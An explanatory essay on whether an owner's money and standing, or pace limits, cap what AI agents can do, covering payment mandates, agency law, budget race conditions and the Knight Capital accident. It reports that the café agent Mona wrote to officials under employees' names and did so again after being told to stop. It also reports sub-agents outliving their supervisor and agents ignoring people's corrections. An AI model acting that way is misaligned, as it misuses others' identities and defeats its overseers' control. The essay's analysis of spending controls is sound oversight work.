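# Do an owner's money and standing, rather than speed limits, cap what AI agents can do on one account?

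## What does an AI agent borrow from the owner of an account?

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It can search a shop's catalogue, pay for an order, send messages, file a form or rent a server. Most of these actions require an account, and the person or firm the account belongs to is the *owner*, whom lawyers call the principal. The other party to an action, such as a shop, a bank, a platform or the reader of a message, is the *counterparty*.

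Meta's Muse and other personal assistants recently became able to buy things with people's credit cards, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, though such purchases are still few. An owner may run one agent or several hundred, and it is not obvious what limits how much they can do in total. One answer is the owner's *assets* (money, property, and the credit others extend because of them) and *standing* (the legal identity, reputation and record that make others willing to deal with the owner), which all the agents share. The other answer is that fast agents working in parallel can do a great deal before assets or standing limit them, so an account also needs a *pace limit*, a cap on how many acts it may perform in a given time. Which answer is better depends on what an agent borrows from its owner.

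### One purchase from instruction to settlement

Suppose an owner tells an agent to buy two office chairs for no more than $400, then goes into a meeting. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies how an agent can make such a purchase while the owner is away.

Before leaving, the owner approves the constraints on a screen that no language model may operate, and signs two documents that give the agent permission in a form strangers can check. The checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate shows the payment firms what it may pay. Both are "open" at this stage, meaning that they set limits without naming a particular basket. They carry the agent's cryptographic key so that nobody else can use them, and AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.

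The agent's own part of the job is then to search, compare and fill a basket, and the shop sends back a signed statement of the contents and price. The shop can refuse, because an owner may attract a willing seller but can't compel one. Mint reports that Amazon blocked Muse from making purchases in September and that United Airlines has said it will keep personal assistants from booking tickets, while Walmart has said it will let customers authorise agents.

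Next the agent signs a "closed" payment mandate, tied to this one basket, and sends it to the credential provider, the firm that looks after the owner's card or wallet. That firm compares the closed mandate with the owner's constraints and, if they match, releases a payment credential. The credential and the money or credit line behind it belong to the owner. The shop also compares the basket with the constraints, and its payment processor confirms that the credential covers this basket. If a check fails, the agent gets an error message and the purchase does not go through.

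At settlement the card issuer pays the shop and bills the owner. The signed mandates and receipts can later serve as evidence of what the owner approved, and disputes are harder to resolve without them. In Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, a hypothetical shopper's agent buys running shoes the shopper would never have chosen, and the question is whether anyone can prove what the shopper authorised. Panelists in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) discussed how a bank may see what the agent spent without seeing what the owner allowed.

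The issuer had already granted a credit line because the owner had repaid earlier debts, and the shop, which has never met the owner, relies on the issuer's judgment. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, draw the general point from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of American law on people who act for others. A seller who deals with an intermediary wants to know who the principal is in order to assess that person's "reputation, assets, and other indicia of creditworthiness".

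Some owners give their agents their card number. JPMorgan Chase tries to block agents that use its cards this way, but executives at other large banks told a newspaper that detecting and stopping them is difficult or impossible. Refusing to deal with agents has little effect if a company can't tell an agent from its owner. The payments firm Stripe offers a stricter arrangement, a one-time virtual card limited to the exact purchase amount.

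An agent has no money or legal personhood of its own. Nirav Kamdar, Amazon Pay's technology chief, told a panel that responsibility must rest with the human or regulated entity behind the agent (Lukka, 2026, *BFSI Summit*). *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines the right to use an agent so that the owner can revoke its access, and the agent acts under the owner's identity and gets no permissions the owner lacks. An agent can still bring a little standing from elsewhere. Visa's and Mastercard's purchase tokens can indicate whether it is trusted, and AP2 allows for lists of trusted agent providers.

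### When the agent's act counts as the owner's

One kind of permission in the law of agency is *actual authority*, which covers what the owner has told the agent to do. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to send a document overnight for at most $100. The agent acts within its actual authority if it picks a $95 courier.

*Implied authority* is the part of actual authority that covers what the owner left unsaid but the agent reasonably understands the owner to want. An assistant told only that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning probably has authority to choose a $150 courier, even though others charge $100 and $75.

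*Apparent authority* depends on what the owner has led the counterparty to believe. If a firm has always paid for its buyer's orders from a supplier, and then privately forbids the buyer to order more, the supplier, if unaware of the change, can usually hold the firm to the next order.

No one else can see a limit that exists only in an agent's instructions. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an owner who tells fifty agents to spend no more than $100 each may still owe for what they order beyond that, if the owner's own conduct gave sellers reason to rely on the agents. A signed mandate makes the limit visible. Desai and Riedl think software can handle this better than the law does with human agents, because a system can block a transaction until the counterparty has seen who the principal is and how far the agent's authority extends.

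They also warn against treating an AI agent as a legal agent in the full sense, because legal agency rests on mutual consent and software does not consent. The threat of a penalty does not work on software either. A human courier clerk who spends $150 against a $100 limit can end up owing the $50, but software has no money of its own, so the loss must fall on the owner, the counterparty or the firm that supplied the agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

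### A hundred agents, still one owner

An owner who runs a hundred agents can give each one its own key, mandates and virtual card. Together the agents can search a hundred catalogues and fill a hundred baskets in the time one agent would take to fill its first. But all the cards draw on the same bank balance and credit line, and the owner is the only person a court can summon. The agents also share the owner's reputation, so if one of them pesters a supplier, the supplier may refuse to deal with the other ninety-nine.

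Some of the checks in the purchase above do not account for many agents spending from one account. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, which stops it from approving several baskets on one permission. But that rule applies to each mandate separately, and the verification steps in the specification do not add up a hundred individually valid mandates and compare the total with what the owner has. Whoever keeps the balance or sets the credit line has to do that.

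### Who holds the two views

In its strongest form, the *assets-and-standing view* holds that almost anything an agent does that matters outside its own computer needs someone else's cooperation. For example, a seller must ship, a bank must pay, or a platform must publish. Those parties cooperate because of the owner's assets and standing, neither of which grows when the owner starts more agents. On this view, speed lets the agents reach the limit set by those assets and standing sooner, but doesn't raise it.

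The closest published argument is probably Desai and Riedl's article, which responds to the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's worry about an agent that orders a thousand pizzas. They argue that no agent can complete a purchase without the seller's cooperation, and that commerce between strangers has long relied on institutions such as letters of credit, card networks and customs of trade to manage the risk. They concede that agents, because they may be faster, might err at a greater rate and cost than humans.

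Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that payments are countable and pass through a few large institutions that can see and block them. Withdrawing an agent's access to those institutions could therefore work as a kill switch, because AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale", at least in today's economy. Agents could hold cryptocurrency, but Denton answers that they would still need exchanges to turn it into ordinary money. His argument strongly supports the claim that money is a bottleneck. It gives less support to the claim that money alone is enough of a limit, because his list of possible rules includes caps on the volume of an agent's transactions as well as their value, and a volume cap that applies to a fixed period is a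 pace limit.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a loosely related argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They write that much of what restrains AI is, and should be, outside the technology itself, so an AI cannot escape it by improving its own design. They have in mind laws, organisations and slow adoption. An account owner's bank balance would fit the description, but they do not discuss it.

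The *speed view* starts from the observation that people built these constraints for people. Card payment, according to AP2's documentation, assumes that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website. Lawsuits, bad reviews and credit ratings all take time to arrive, and someone who manages a few dozen acts a day can't do much in the meantime, but agents can. If a constraint takes a day to respond, it can't stop anything the agents do that day, and a hundred agents can do a hundred times as much. Some acts, such as sending a message, also cost so little that a shortage of money never prevents them. On this view, an owner with modest means and no particular reputation could still cause effects far out of proportion to both.

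Blycha and colleagues write that questions about who answers for an agent are resolved "slowly, retrospectively, and through analogue legal processes", while agents act at machine speed. They are promoting their own remedy, a registry of agents with legal terms that a computer evaluates at the time of each act, so they have reason to portray existing institutions as inadequate. The registry would make checks on authority faster but would not cap the number of acts, which suggests that their concern is the delay.

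*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a different worry, that agents could rapidly make many small decisions that are each harmless but together destructive. A check on individual acts, however quick, would let all of them through. This is a better argument for limiting volume than any argument about slow courts, although the passage describes billions of agents across a whole society rather than a few hundred on one account.

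The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that major legislation takes years while AI capabilities improve month by month, but that concerns how fast AI develops, not how fast an agent acts. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), raises a separate problem. She points out that the law has always been enforced against corporations and other nonhuman persons through humans who could be found and prosecuted, and that some agents have no such identifiable human. If so, standing cannot constrain those agents, however slowly they work, because there is no owner to hold it.

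Nobody seems to have argued at length about whether one owner's assets and standing make a speed limit unnecessary. The writers above each hold part of one view, usually to support some other conclusion.

### Before or after, doing or repaying

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all constraints as if they worked at the same moment, when some work before an act and others after it. Under a *hard cap*, someone checks each act against a limit beforehand and refuses any act that would exceed it. For constraints that work afterward, the *response lag* is the time between an act and the moment the constraint stops further acts.

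Suppose an owner has $5,000 and runs fifty agents, each of which places ten $40 orders an hour, for a total of $20,000 an hour. If the bank checks the balance before approving each order, it approves 125 orders in about a quarter of an hour and refuses the next one. Doubling the number of agents only makes the refusal come sooner. If instead the sellers ship on trust and nobody adds up the orders until the end of an eight-hour day, the agents commit the owner to $160,000 with the same $5,000 in the account. The excess of $155,000 is the *overshoot*, and doubling the number of agents more than doubles it.

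People also confuse two limits that an owner's wealth may set. It may limit what the account can do, as when an empty balance stops a purchase, or only what the owner can repay after harm has occurred. Desai and Riedl describe a user who has an agent publish 100,000 posts that falsely call a politician a foreign puppet. If posting is free, a balance of $5,000 would not prevent this. If a court later awarded the politician $2 million, she would probably collect no more than that balance. Conversely, an agent with only a $400 virtual card can spend very little, even if its owner is a billionaire who could repay almost anything.

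When an owner buys on credit, the spending limit tends to rise and fall with what the owner can repay, because the lender checks this before setting the limit. Nobody asked the politician to make such an assessment, and she didn't make one.

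## Why might a thousand agents on one account be able to spend no more than one?

The assets-and-standing view rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose an owner has $10,000 in a bank account and no credit line, and the bank refuses any payment larger than the balance. One agent can spend $10,000. A thousand agents can also spend $10,000 between them, since every dollar one agent pays out is a dollar the others no longer have. If B is the opening balance and s1, s2 and so on are the amounts that N agents spend, then

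s1 + s2 + … + sN ≤ B

The number of agents, N, does not appear on the right-hand side, so adding agents doesn't raise the total. If an account holds $10,000 and the owner issues a thousand virtual cards with a limit of $100 each, the first hundred agents to use theirs in full will empty the account, and the other nine hundred cards will be useless.

### The agents' own bill

Agents also cost money to run, because the owner usually pays a model provider for the computation. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, considers a business that runs 1,000 agent sessions a day at an average cost of $0.50. If the owner pays that bill from the same $10,000, a thousand sessions leave $9,500 for everything else and 20,000 sessions leave nothing. Writing c for the cost of running each agent, the limit becomes

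s1 + s2 + … + sN ≤ B − Nc

so a thousand agents can spend slightly less than one can. The owner's budget also limits how many agents there can be, since N can't exceed B divided by c.

Fifty cents is small compared with a $400 order for office chairs, so running costs do little to limit agents that make a few large purchases. They matter more when agents work for a long time without achieving anything. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share files and a group chat. One agent referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, even though people kept telling them there wasn't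 one.

The owner may not know how many agents are running. Reid and colleagues warn that when someone shuts down a supervising agent, the sub-agents it started can keep running unnoticed. They recommend capping the number of sub-agents and the resources they use, because a running bill doesn't limit spending until someone compares it with the budget.

### Money that comes back

The inequality leaves out income. An agent that buys chairs for $400 and resells them for $450 can spend the same $400 again next week. A trader who bought $10,000 of stock and resold it every week would pay suppliers $520,000 in a year without overdrawing the account. The balance limits how much the agents can lose, but they can pay out more than that over time by spending what they earn from sales. A thousand agents can therefore spend more than one if they find more customers.

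A defender of the assets view can reply that the account still grows only with other people's cooperation, because customers have to decide to buy and lenders to lend. On this view, the cap is real but can change. That seems right, but the size of the cap then depends partly on how good the agents are at business.

### One licence, however many agents use it

Some forms of standing don't grow with the number of agents. A café with one alcohol licence still has one licence if a hundred agents manage it, and a shareholder with 100 votes can't cast 200 by employing a second agent. A lender who wants the owner's personal guarantee gets one guarantor with one set of assets.

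But unlike a licence or a signature, a vote is used up when it is cast. The café can sell any number of drinks under its licence, and agents authorised to sign for an owner could sign a thousand contracts in a morning. Each contract needs a willing counterparty, and the owner's balance will eventually limit those that require payment, but having only one signature doesn't limit the number of contracts. This part of the argument shows that agents can't multiply the owner's rights, which is a weaker conclusion than the one about money.

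### Agents in charge of a shop

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, has been testing whether agents can make a balance grow. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, ordered from wholesalers and dealt with customers over the office chat. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and also played the wholesaler, though the agent had no indication of this. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the agent's instructions, which included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

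Claudius lost money running its shop. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many tungsten cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase with newer models, better tools and more agents. One new agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets, and another, Clothius, designed and ordered merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Claudius, the original agent, still could not pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted a human to check its purchases first.

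It is hard to tell how much the extra agents contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning, which presumably added to computing costs without producing any sales.

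Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their own newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire inventory, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). By then the business had grown beyond a single fridge. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported seven vending machines with total sales, not profits, of just over $14,000.

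Later experiments involve more money. The founders of Andon Labs put $100,000 in an account for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent named Luna a debit card and instructions to build a profitable business. After about four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. It was still losing money fast at the time of a visit that Slashdot summarised in September 2026.

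An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm since it opened in April 2026. UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* puts the initial budget at more than $21,000. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by May the café had sold more than $5,700 in food and drink and had less than $5,000 left. Much of the money had gone on setting up, and some of it was spent unwisely. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove.

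These businesses are small examples of several agents working for one owner. Each had a lead agent, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics (Fortune, 2026). Dividing the work this way added no money to the budget, as the assets view predicts. But the experiments are weak evidence for the view as a whole, because poor judgement limited the businesses more than their balances did. A better shopkeeper would have made a profit and so raised its own limit. People also supervised the agents throughout, and nobody has tested a thousand agents this way.

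The experiments are more informative about standing. Andon Market's three-year lease costs $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total. That is nearly three times Luna's budget, so the landlord must have relied on Andon Labs' promise to pay. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and is the legal employer of the staff Luna interviewed. Luna also applied for a loan, which a lender would have to approve.

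Mona used standing that was not its owner's by writing to the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees. It reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. After being told to stop, it did this again under a different colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The café could not get a second licence this way, but an agent can type someone else's name much more easily than it can spend someone else's money. An owner's identity is therefore a less secure limit than the owner's balance.

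### Two withdrawals of $99 from $100

The argument about money depends on the bank refusing any payment the balance can't cover. To do that reliably, the bank's software has to finish checking and deducting one payment before it checks the next.

Suppose the account holds $100 and two agents each ask to withdraw $99 at the same instant. The software reads the balance, checks that it covers the request, and then writes the new balance. If the first withdrawal finishes before the second begins, the second fails because only $1 is left. But the software may read $100 for both requests before it writes a new balance for either. Both requests then pass the check, the agents withdraw $198 in total, and the software records a balance of $1 each time.

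Programmers call this a *race condition* because the result depends on which steps finish first. When it occurs, the arithmetic at the start no longer holds. With two agents, the overshoot is $98. If a thousand agents made the same request and the software read the balance for all of them before updating it, they could withdraw $99,000. In the worst case, the limit is N times B, so the number of agents matters as much as the balance.

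In *ACIDRain* (2017), Warszawski and Bailis looked for such flaws in twelve popular e-commerce applications, which together ran on about two million websites. They found 22 vulnerabilities that could let someone overspend a gift card, take goods without paying or corrupt a shop's stock records. Seventeen came from the way programmers had written the applications, so a stricter database setting would not have removed them. The paper also describes how an attacker used such a flaw in March 2014 to overdraw accounts at Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, and took all the bitcoins it stored, forcing it to close.

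The findings are nine years old, and the developers may well have fixed these faults. The explanation of why nobody had noticed them is less dated. For many businesses, a few transactions a second is a lot of trade, and at that rate two requests seldom collide. A thousand agents working for one owner could cause collisions all day, even if nobody intended an attack.

On a single system, programmers have a well-known remedy. They make reading, checking and deducting one indivisible step, usually by locking the balance until the step is complete, so the second withdrawal has to wait briefly and then fails.

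### Overruns in agent software

The race also occurs in software that people use to run agents. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026, mostly from public bug reports, in which agents went over budget on their own running costs. The cases came from 21 software frameworks. A retry that costs a few cents can repeat until it has cost thousands of dollars if nothing adds up the total and the operator finds out late. Because Khan set out to find overruns, the count shows that the problem recurs in software by different developers, but it does not show how common the problem is.

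These cases weaken the claim that running costs limit the number of agents. Some of the frameworks had no spending cap. In eleven incidents, Khan identifies a race condition in which a parent agent shares a budget among several sub-agents and more than one of them spends the same money. When he reproduced it in a test, a version without a lock overspent in all 30 runs, while a version with a properly locked counter overspent in none.

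Khan's own solution uses the programming language Rust to treat a budget as an object that a program can hand over but can't copy. If a programmer writes code in which two agents hold the same budget, the code will not compile. For one agent working alone, a four-line counter in Python did just as well. His method has the advantage of not relying on a programmer to remember the lock.

Checking beforehand can tie up extra money, because nobody knows exactly what a call to a language model will cost until it is over. Khan's software first reserves a cautious estimate, by default four to six times the actual cost. In his example of 1,000 sessions, the owner sets aside about $3,000 to cover $500 of use. More exact estimates reduce the reserve to roughly the real cost but add about one to two seconds to every call.

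### How two payments become three

A lock works when one system handles every request. But agents often work on different computers and pay through outside firms, and messages between them can get lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which every step looks correct. An owner authorises two payments, and a coordinating program assigns one to agent A and the other to agent B.

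1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator waits, concludes that A has crashed, and returns A's unused payment to the common budget.
4. B receives the returned payment and spends it.
5. A's original request, which was only slow, goes through.

The owner authorised two payments but has made three. The mistake was in step 3, where the coordinator took silence to mean that the payment had failed. Waiting longer would not have been safe either, because however long the silence lasts, the coordinator cannot tell whether the request never arrived or the payment went through and the confirmation is late.

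Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget. In their system every unit of the budget is always in exactly one of six states:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

*Available* units are free to spend, and units *in transit* are moving from one agent's budget to another's. The system marks a unit as *reserved* before it sends a payment, and as *quarantined* once the payment may have gone out. A *committed* unit has been spent. In the example, B's first payment is committed and A's is quarantined, so neither of the two units is available and B cannot spend any more.

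A payment can leave quarantine when the system receives an authenticated receipt, or when the payment gateway (the service every payment must pass through) certifies that the payment has not happened and that the gateway will reject the request if it arrives later. If neither arrives, the owner can write the money off as forfeited. The money never becomes available again just because time has passed. Zhu and Wang also require each real payment to correspond to exactly one reservation, so that what the agents have spent, plus the most that the uncertain payments could cost, never exceeds the budget.

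Payment systems already attach a unique key to each request so that a repeated request does not charge the owner twice. Zhu and Wang point out that this does not protect the budget, because two requests with different keys can still spend the same dollar.

The remedy can leave money stuck. If the shop's reply about the $400 chairs never comes, the owner can't spend that $400 on anything else, perhaps ever. But even when messages are lost, a thousand agents can't spend more than the budget, though they may spend less.

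### Agents that lose contact

A related problem arises when a network failure splits the agents into two groups that can't reach each other. If each group has a copy of the balance showing enough for one payment, each can check its copy and pay. When the connection returns, the system may merge the two records into a balance of zero, which looks correct even though two payments have gone out.

No rule for reading the shared balance can prevent overspending if agents keep paying while out of contact. An agent that has lost contact with another group cannot tell whether that group has already spent the last of the money. If the rule lets the agent pay, it must also let the other group pay in the same position, and together they can overspend. So the agents must either stop paying while they are out of contact or each have money that no other agent can spend. Zhu and Wang prove this formally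 and choose the second option, dividing the budget in advance.

The division is safe but can be wasteful. If an owner splits $10,000 equally among a thousand agents, each has $10 and none can buy the chairs, even if the other 999 are idle. One agent with the whole $10,000 could order them immediately. In Zhu and Wang's system, agents can pass unused money to one another, but some transfers require contact with a coordinator, which a cut-off agent lacks. So the owner of a thousand agents has to choose between letting them all draw on the full amount and letting them work when the network fails.

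### What the proofs take for granted

Zhu and Wang prove that their system never exceeds the budget if nine assumptions hold. They assume that nobody can forge a budget or an identity, that the system issues each budget only once, and that each agent's store updates its entries completely or not at all, even in a crash. Every program that relays a request must preserve the payment details, and the system must translate each request into the right amount and type of spending. The gateway must detect repeated requests, reject outdated ones and issue accurate final receipts.

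The remaining two assumptions seem to me the hardest to meet. One is that the gateway can enforce a maximum price for each act before it happens. Khan had trouble doing this with reasoning models, because their providers charge for hidden text whose length he couldn't cap in advance. Zhu and Wang accept that their guarantee does not apply where nobody can enforce a maximum.

The other assumption is that agents can pay only through the gateway. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) relies on the same condition in a protocol meant to keep agents "economically capable but never economically sovereign". The software holds the keys needed to sign payments and checks each request against the owner's rules, including a minimum balance and a budget. It reads the amount from the payment itself rather than trusting the figure an agent reports. Wang says the guarantee is void if an agent can reach the signing function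 by another route.

Zhu and Wang tested their design with automated checks of a limited model and with an experiment in which they deliberately crashed two communicating programs at awkward moments. Spending stayed within the budget in every combination of crashes, retries, duplicates and delays they tried. The checks also caught faulty versions they had deliberately introduced, including one that refunds a payment after a timeout. Zhu and Wang did not test the system in production and make no claim about how it would perform there.

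Even a perfect record of the balance doesn't show whether the owner still wants the purchase. Suppose the agent confirms at nine that the owner has approved the chairs, the owner cancels at ten, and the agent pays at eleven. The payment goes through because the money is there, but the agent has relied on an old permission, much as the two agents with $100 relied on an old balance. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every act that needs it, especially after a delay, a retry or a handoff from another agent.

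Some owners give agents their card number, which bypasses all of these systems except the card issuer's. If the owner has set a $10,000 budget but the card has a $50,000 credit line, the agents can spend up to $50,000.

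## Can fast agents commit more than the owner has before a limit responds?

A balance caps what agents can spend only if something checks it before every payment. Many limits work with a delay. A bank may add up a trader's positions at the end of the day, a cloud provider may total a customer's usage some minutes late, and a manager may have to notice a figure on a screen. Agents that keep ordering during the delay can commit more money than the owner has.

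### Estimating the overshoot

The following formula is not from the literature, and it is deliberately simple. Suppose n agents each make r commitments an hour with an average value of v. If the response lag is t hours, counted from the moment the agents reach the limit, then

overshoot = n × r × v × t

The fifty agents in the earlier example ordered $20,000 of goods an hour and reached their owner's $5,000 after 15 minutes. Nobody added up the orders until the end of an eight-hour day, so t was 7.75 hours and the overshoot was $155,000.

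With a hard cap, the delay t is zero, so there is no overshoot and the assets-and-standing view is right about money. If t is above zero, the number of agents and their speed matter as much as the delay. Doubling the number of agents doubles the overshoot if the limit responds a fixed time after they reach it. If somebody checks at a fixed time of day, doubling the number of agents more than doubles the overshoot, because they also reach the limit sooner and have longer to exceed it before the check.

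The formula also shows how quickly a check has to work. If the owner of the fifty agents could bear an overshoot of $1,000, someone would have to stop the agents within three minutes after they reached the limit. A thousand such agents would overshoot by $1,000 in nine seconds, which is too short for a person to notice a problem, find its cause and act.

All this assumes that sellers keep accepting orders at the same rate. The formula measures what the agents commit, which is usually more than the owner loses, because the owner can return or resell some of the goods.

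The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, did a similar calculation when it introduced a new rule for brokers. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody detects the fault for two minutes, the program places 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Less than two years later, a large broker had a fault of this kind that took 45 minutes to stop.

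### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

Knight Capital, a trading firm in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its software was not an AI agent, but it sent orders on the firm's account without a person approving each one. The main official account of what happened on 1 August 2012 is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a blog post about the case, argues that a regulator's order compares a firm's conduct with the rules and does not explain an accident. The order is therefore better evidence of which controls were missing than of why people at Knight acted as they did.

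Knight used a program called SMARS to carry out its customers' orders. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten orders for 100 shares each to various exchanges, and stop when it had bought the full amount. An old part of the program, Power Peg, had relied on a counter to stop it once an order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

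In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders after the customers had all the shares they wanted.

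In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other companies without owning them, and would have to buy or borrow those shares.

The two positions total $6.65 billion, so Knight's commitments grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. The unwanted trades collected in an internal account, the 33 Account, where Knight had set a $2 million limit. At the average rate, the account would have passed that limit in about 0.8 seconds. The position may have grown more slowly at first, but even at a tenth of that rate, the account would have reached its limit in about eight seconds.

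### Forty-five minutes of looking for the fault

The $2 million limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. But their monitoring program did not display the limits or send automatic alerts, so staff had to know each limit by heart. It also fell behind when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate figures. The 33 Account held positions from several sources, which made them hard to trace.

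From about eight o'clock that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". The emails were an early warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Technicians then searched for the fault while the program kept trading. At one point they tried to shorten t by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse by increasing n, because those servers still contained Power Peg, and new orders began to activate it there too.

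Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Senior staff saw the position growing at the open, so most of the delay came after people knew something was wrong. An earlier alert might have helped, but an automatic stop would have helped much more. Knight already had one that shut down some of one trading group's strategies when their losses passed a limit. It had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

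### What Knight had, and what others let it do

Knight committed far more than it owned. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012), a quarterly report to investors, lists equity (assets minus debts) of about $1.5 billion and cash of $365 million at the end of June. The positions were more than four times the equity and about eighteen times the cash.

This was possible because a broker does not hand over cash before each trade. At the time, American share trades normally settled three business days later, and until then sellers relied on Knight's ability to pay. Knight also had direct access to the exchanges because it was an established broker. Its standing let it buy billions of dollars' worth of shares before it had to pay for them, although a firm's standing can also limit what its account does, since others may refuse to deal with it.

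Selling the shares was expensive, partly because Knight's own orders had moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) reported that the losses seemed to come from selling overvalued shares back into the market at lower prices. Knight Capital Group (2012) put the final loss at $461.1 million including related costs, or about 7% of what the software had committed.

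The loss was less than a third of Knight's equity, so the firm could in principle have covered it, but it nearly failed anyway. Knight Capital Group (2012) told the market that the loss had destroyed the confidence of customers and counterparties and caused a liquidity crisis, meaning that the firm might soon lack the cash for daily operations. On 6 August, five days after the accident, investors led by the financial firm Jefferies put in $400 million in return for preferred stock convertible into about 73% of the company. The New York Stock Exchange let Knight skip the usual shareholder vote because the delay might have ruined the firm. In July 2013 Knight merged with Getco, one of its rescuers.

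Accounts differ on how close Knight Capital Group's broker came to falling below its legal minimum capital. Knight maintained that its regulated subsidiaries met their capital requirements throughout, while the SEC refers to "significant net capital problems". Knight also took a $143 million charge, which Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, attributed to its weaker brand and competitive position. Knight's assets and standing constrained it only over the following days, long after the software had stopped trading.

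Cancelling the trades afterwards would have removed much of the overshoot. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and only those at prices at least 30% away from the opening price, as Arab News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* reported. One of the six, Wizzard Software, had closed at $3.50 the night before and briefly rose above $14. The exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at $4.68 or more, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange*.

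Knight asked the SEC to cancel more of the mistaken trades, and the SEC refused, the Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses", according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. People who had sold shares to Knight at a good price had done nothing wrong, and cancelling their trades would have moved some of Knight's loss onto them. An owner whose agents order too much is in a similar position, because the owner can undo the orders only if the other parties agree or a rule requires them to accept it.

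### What the market access rule requires

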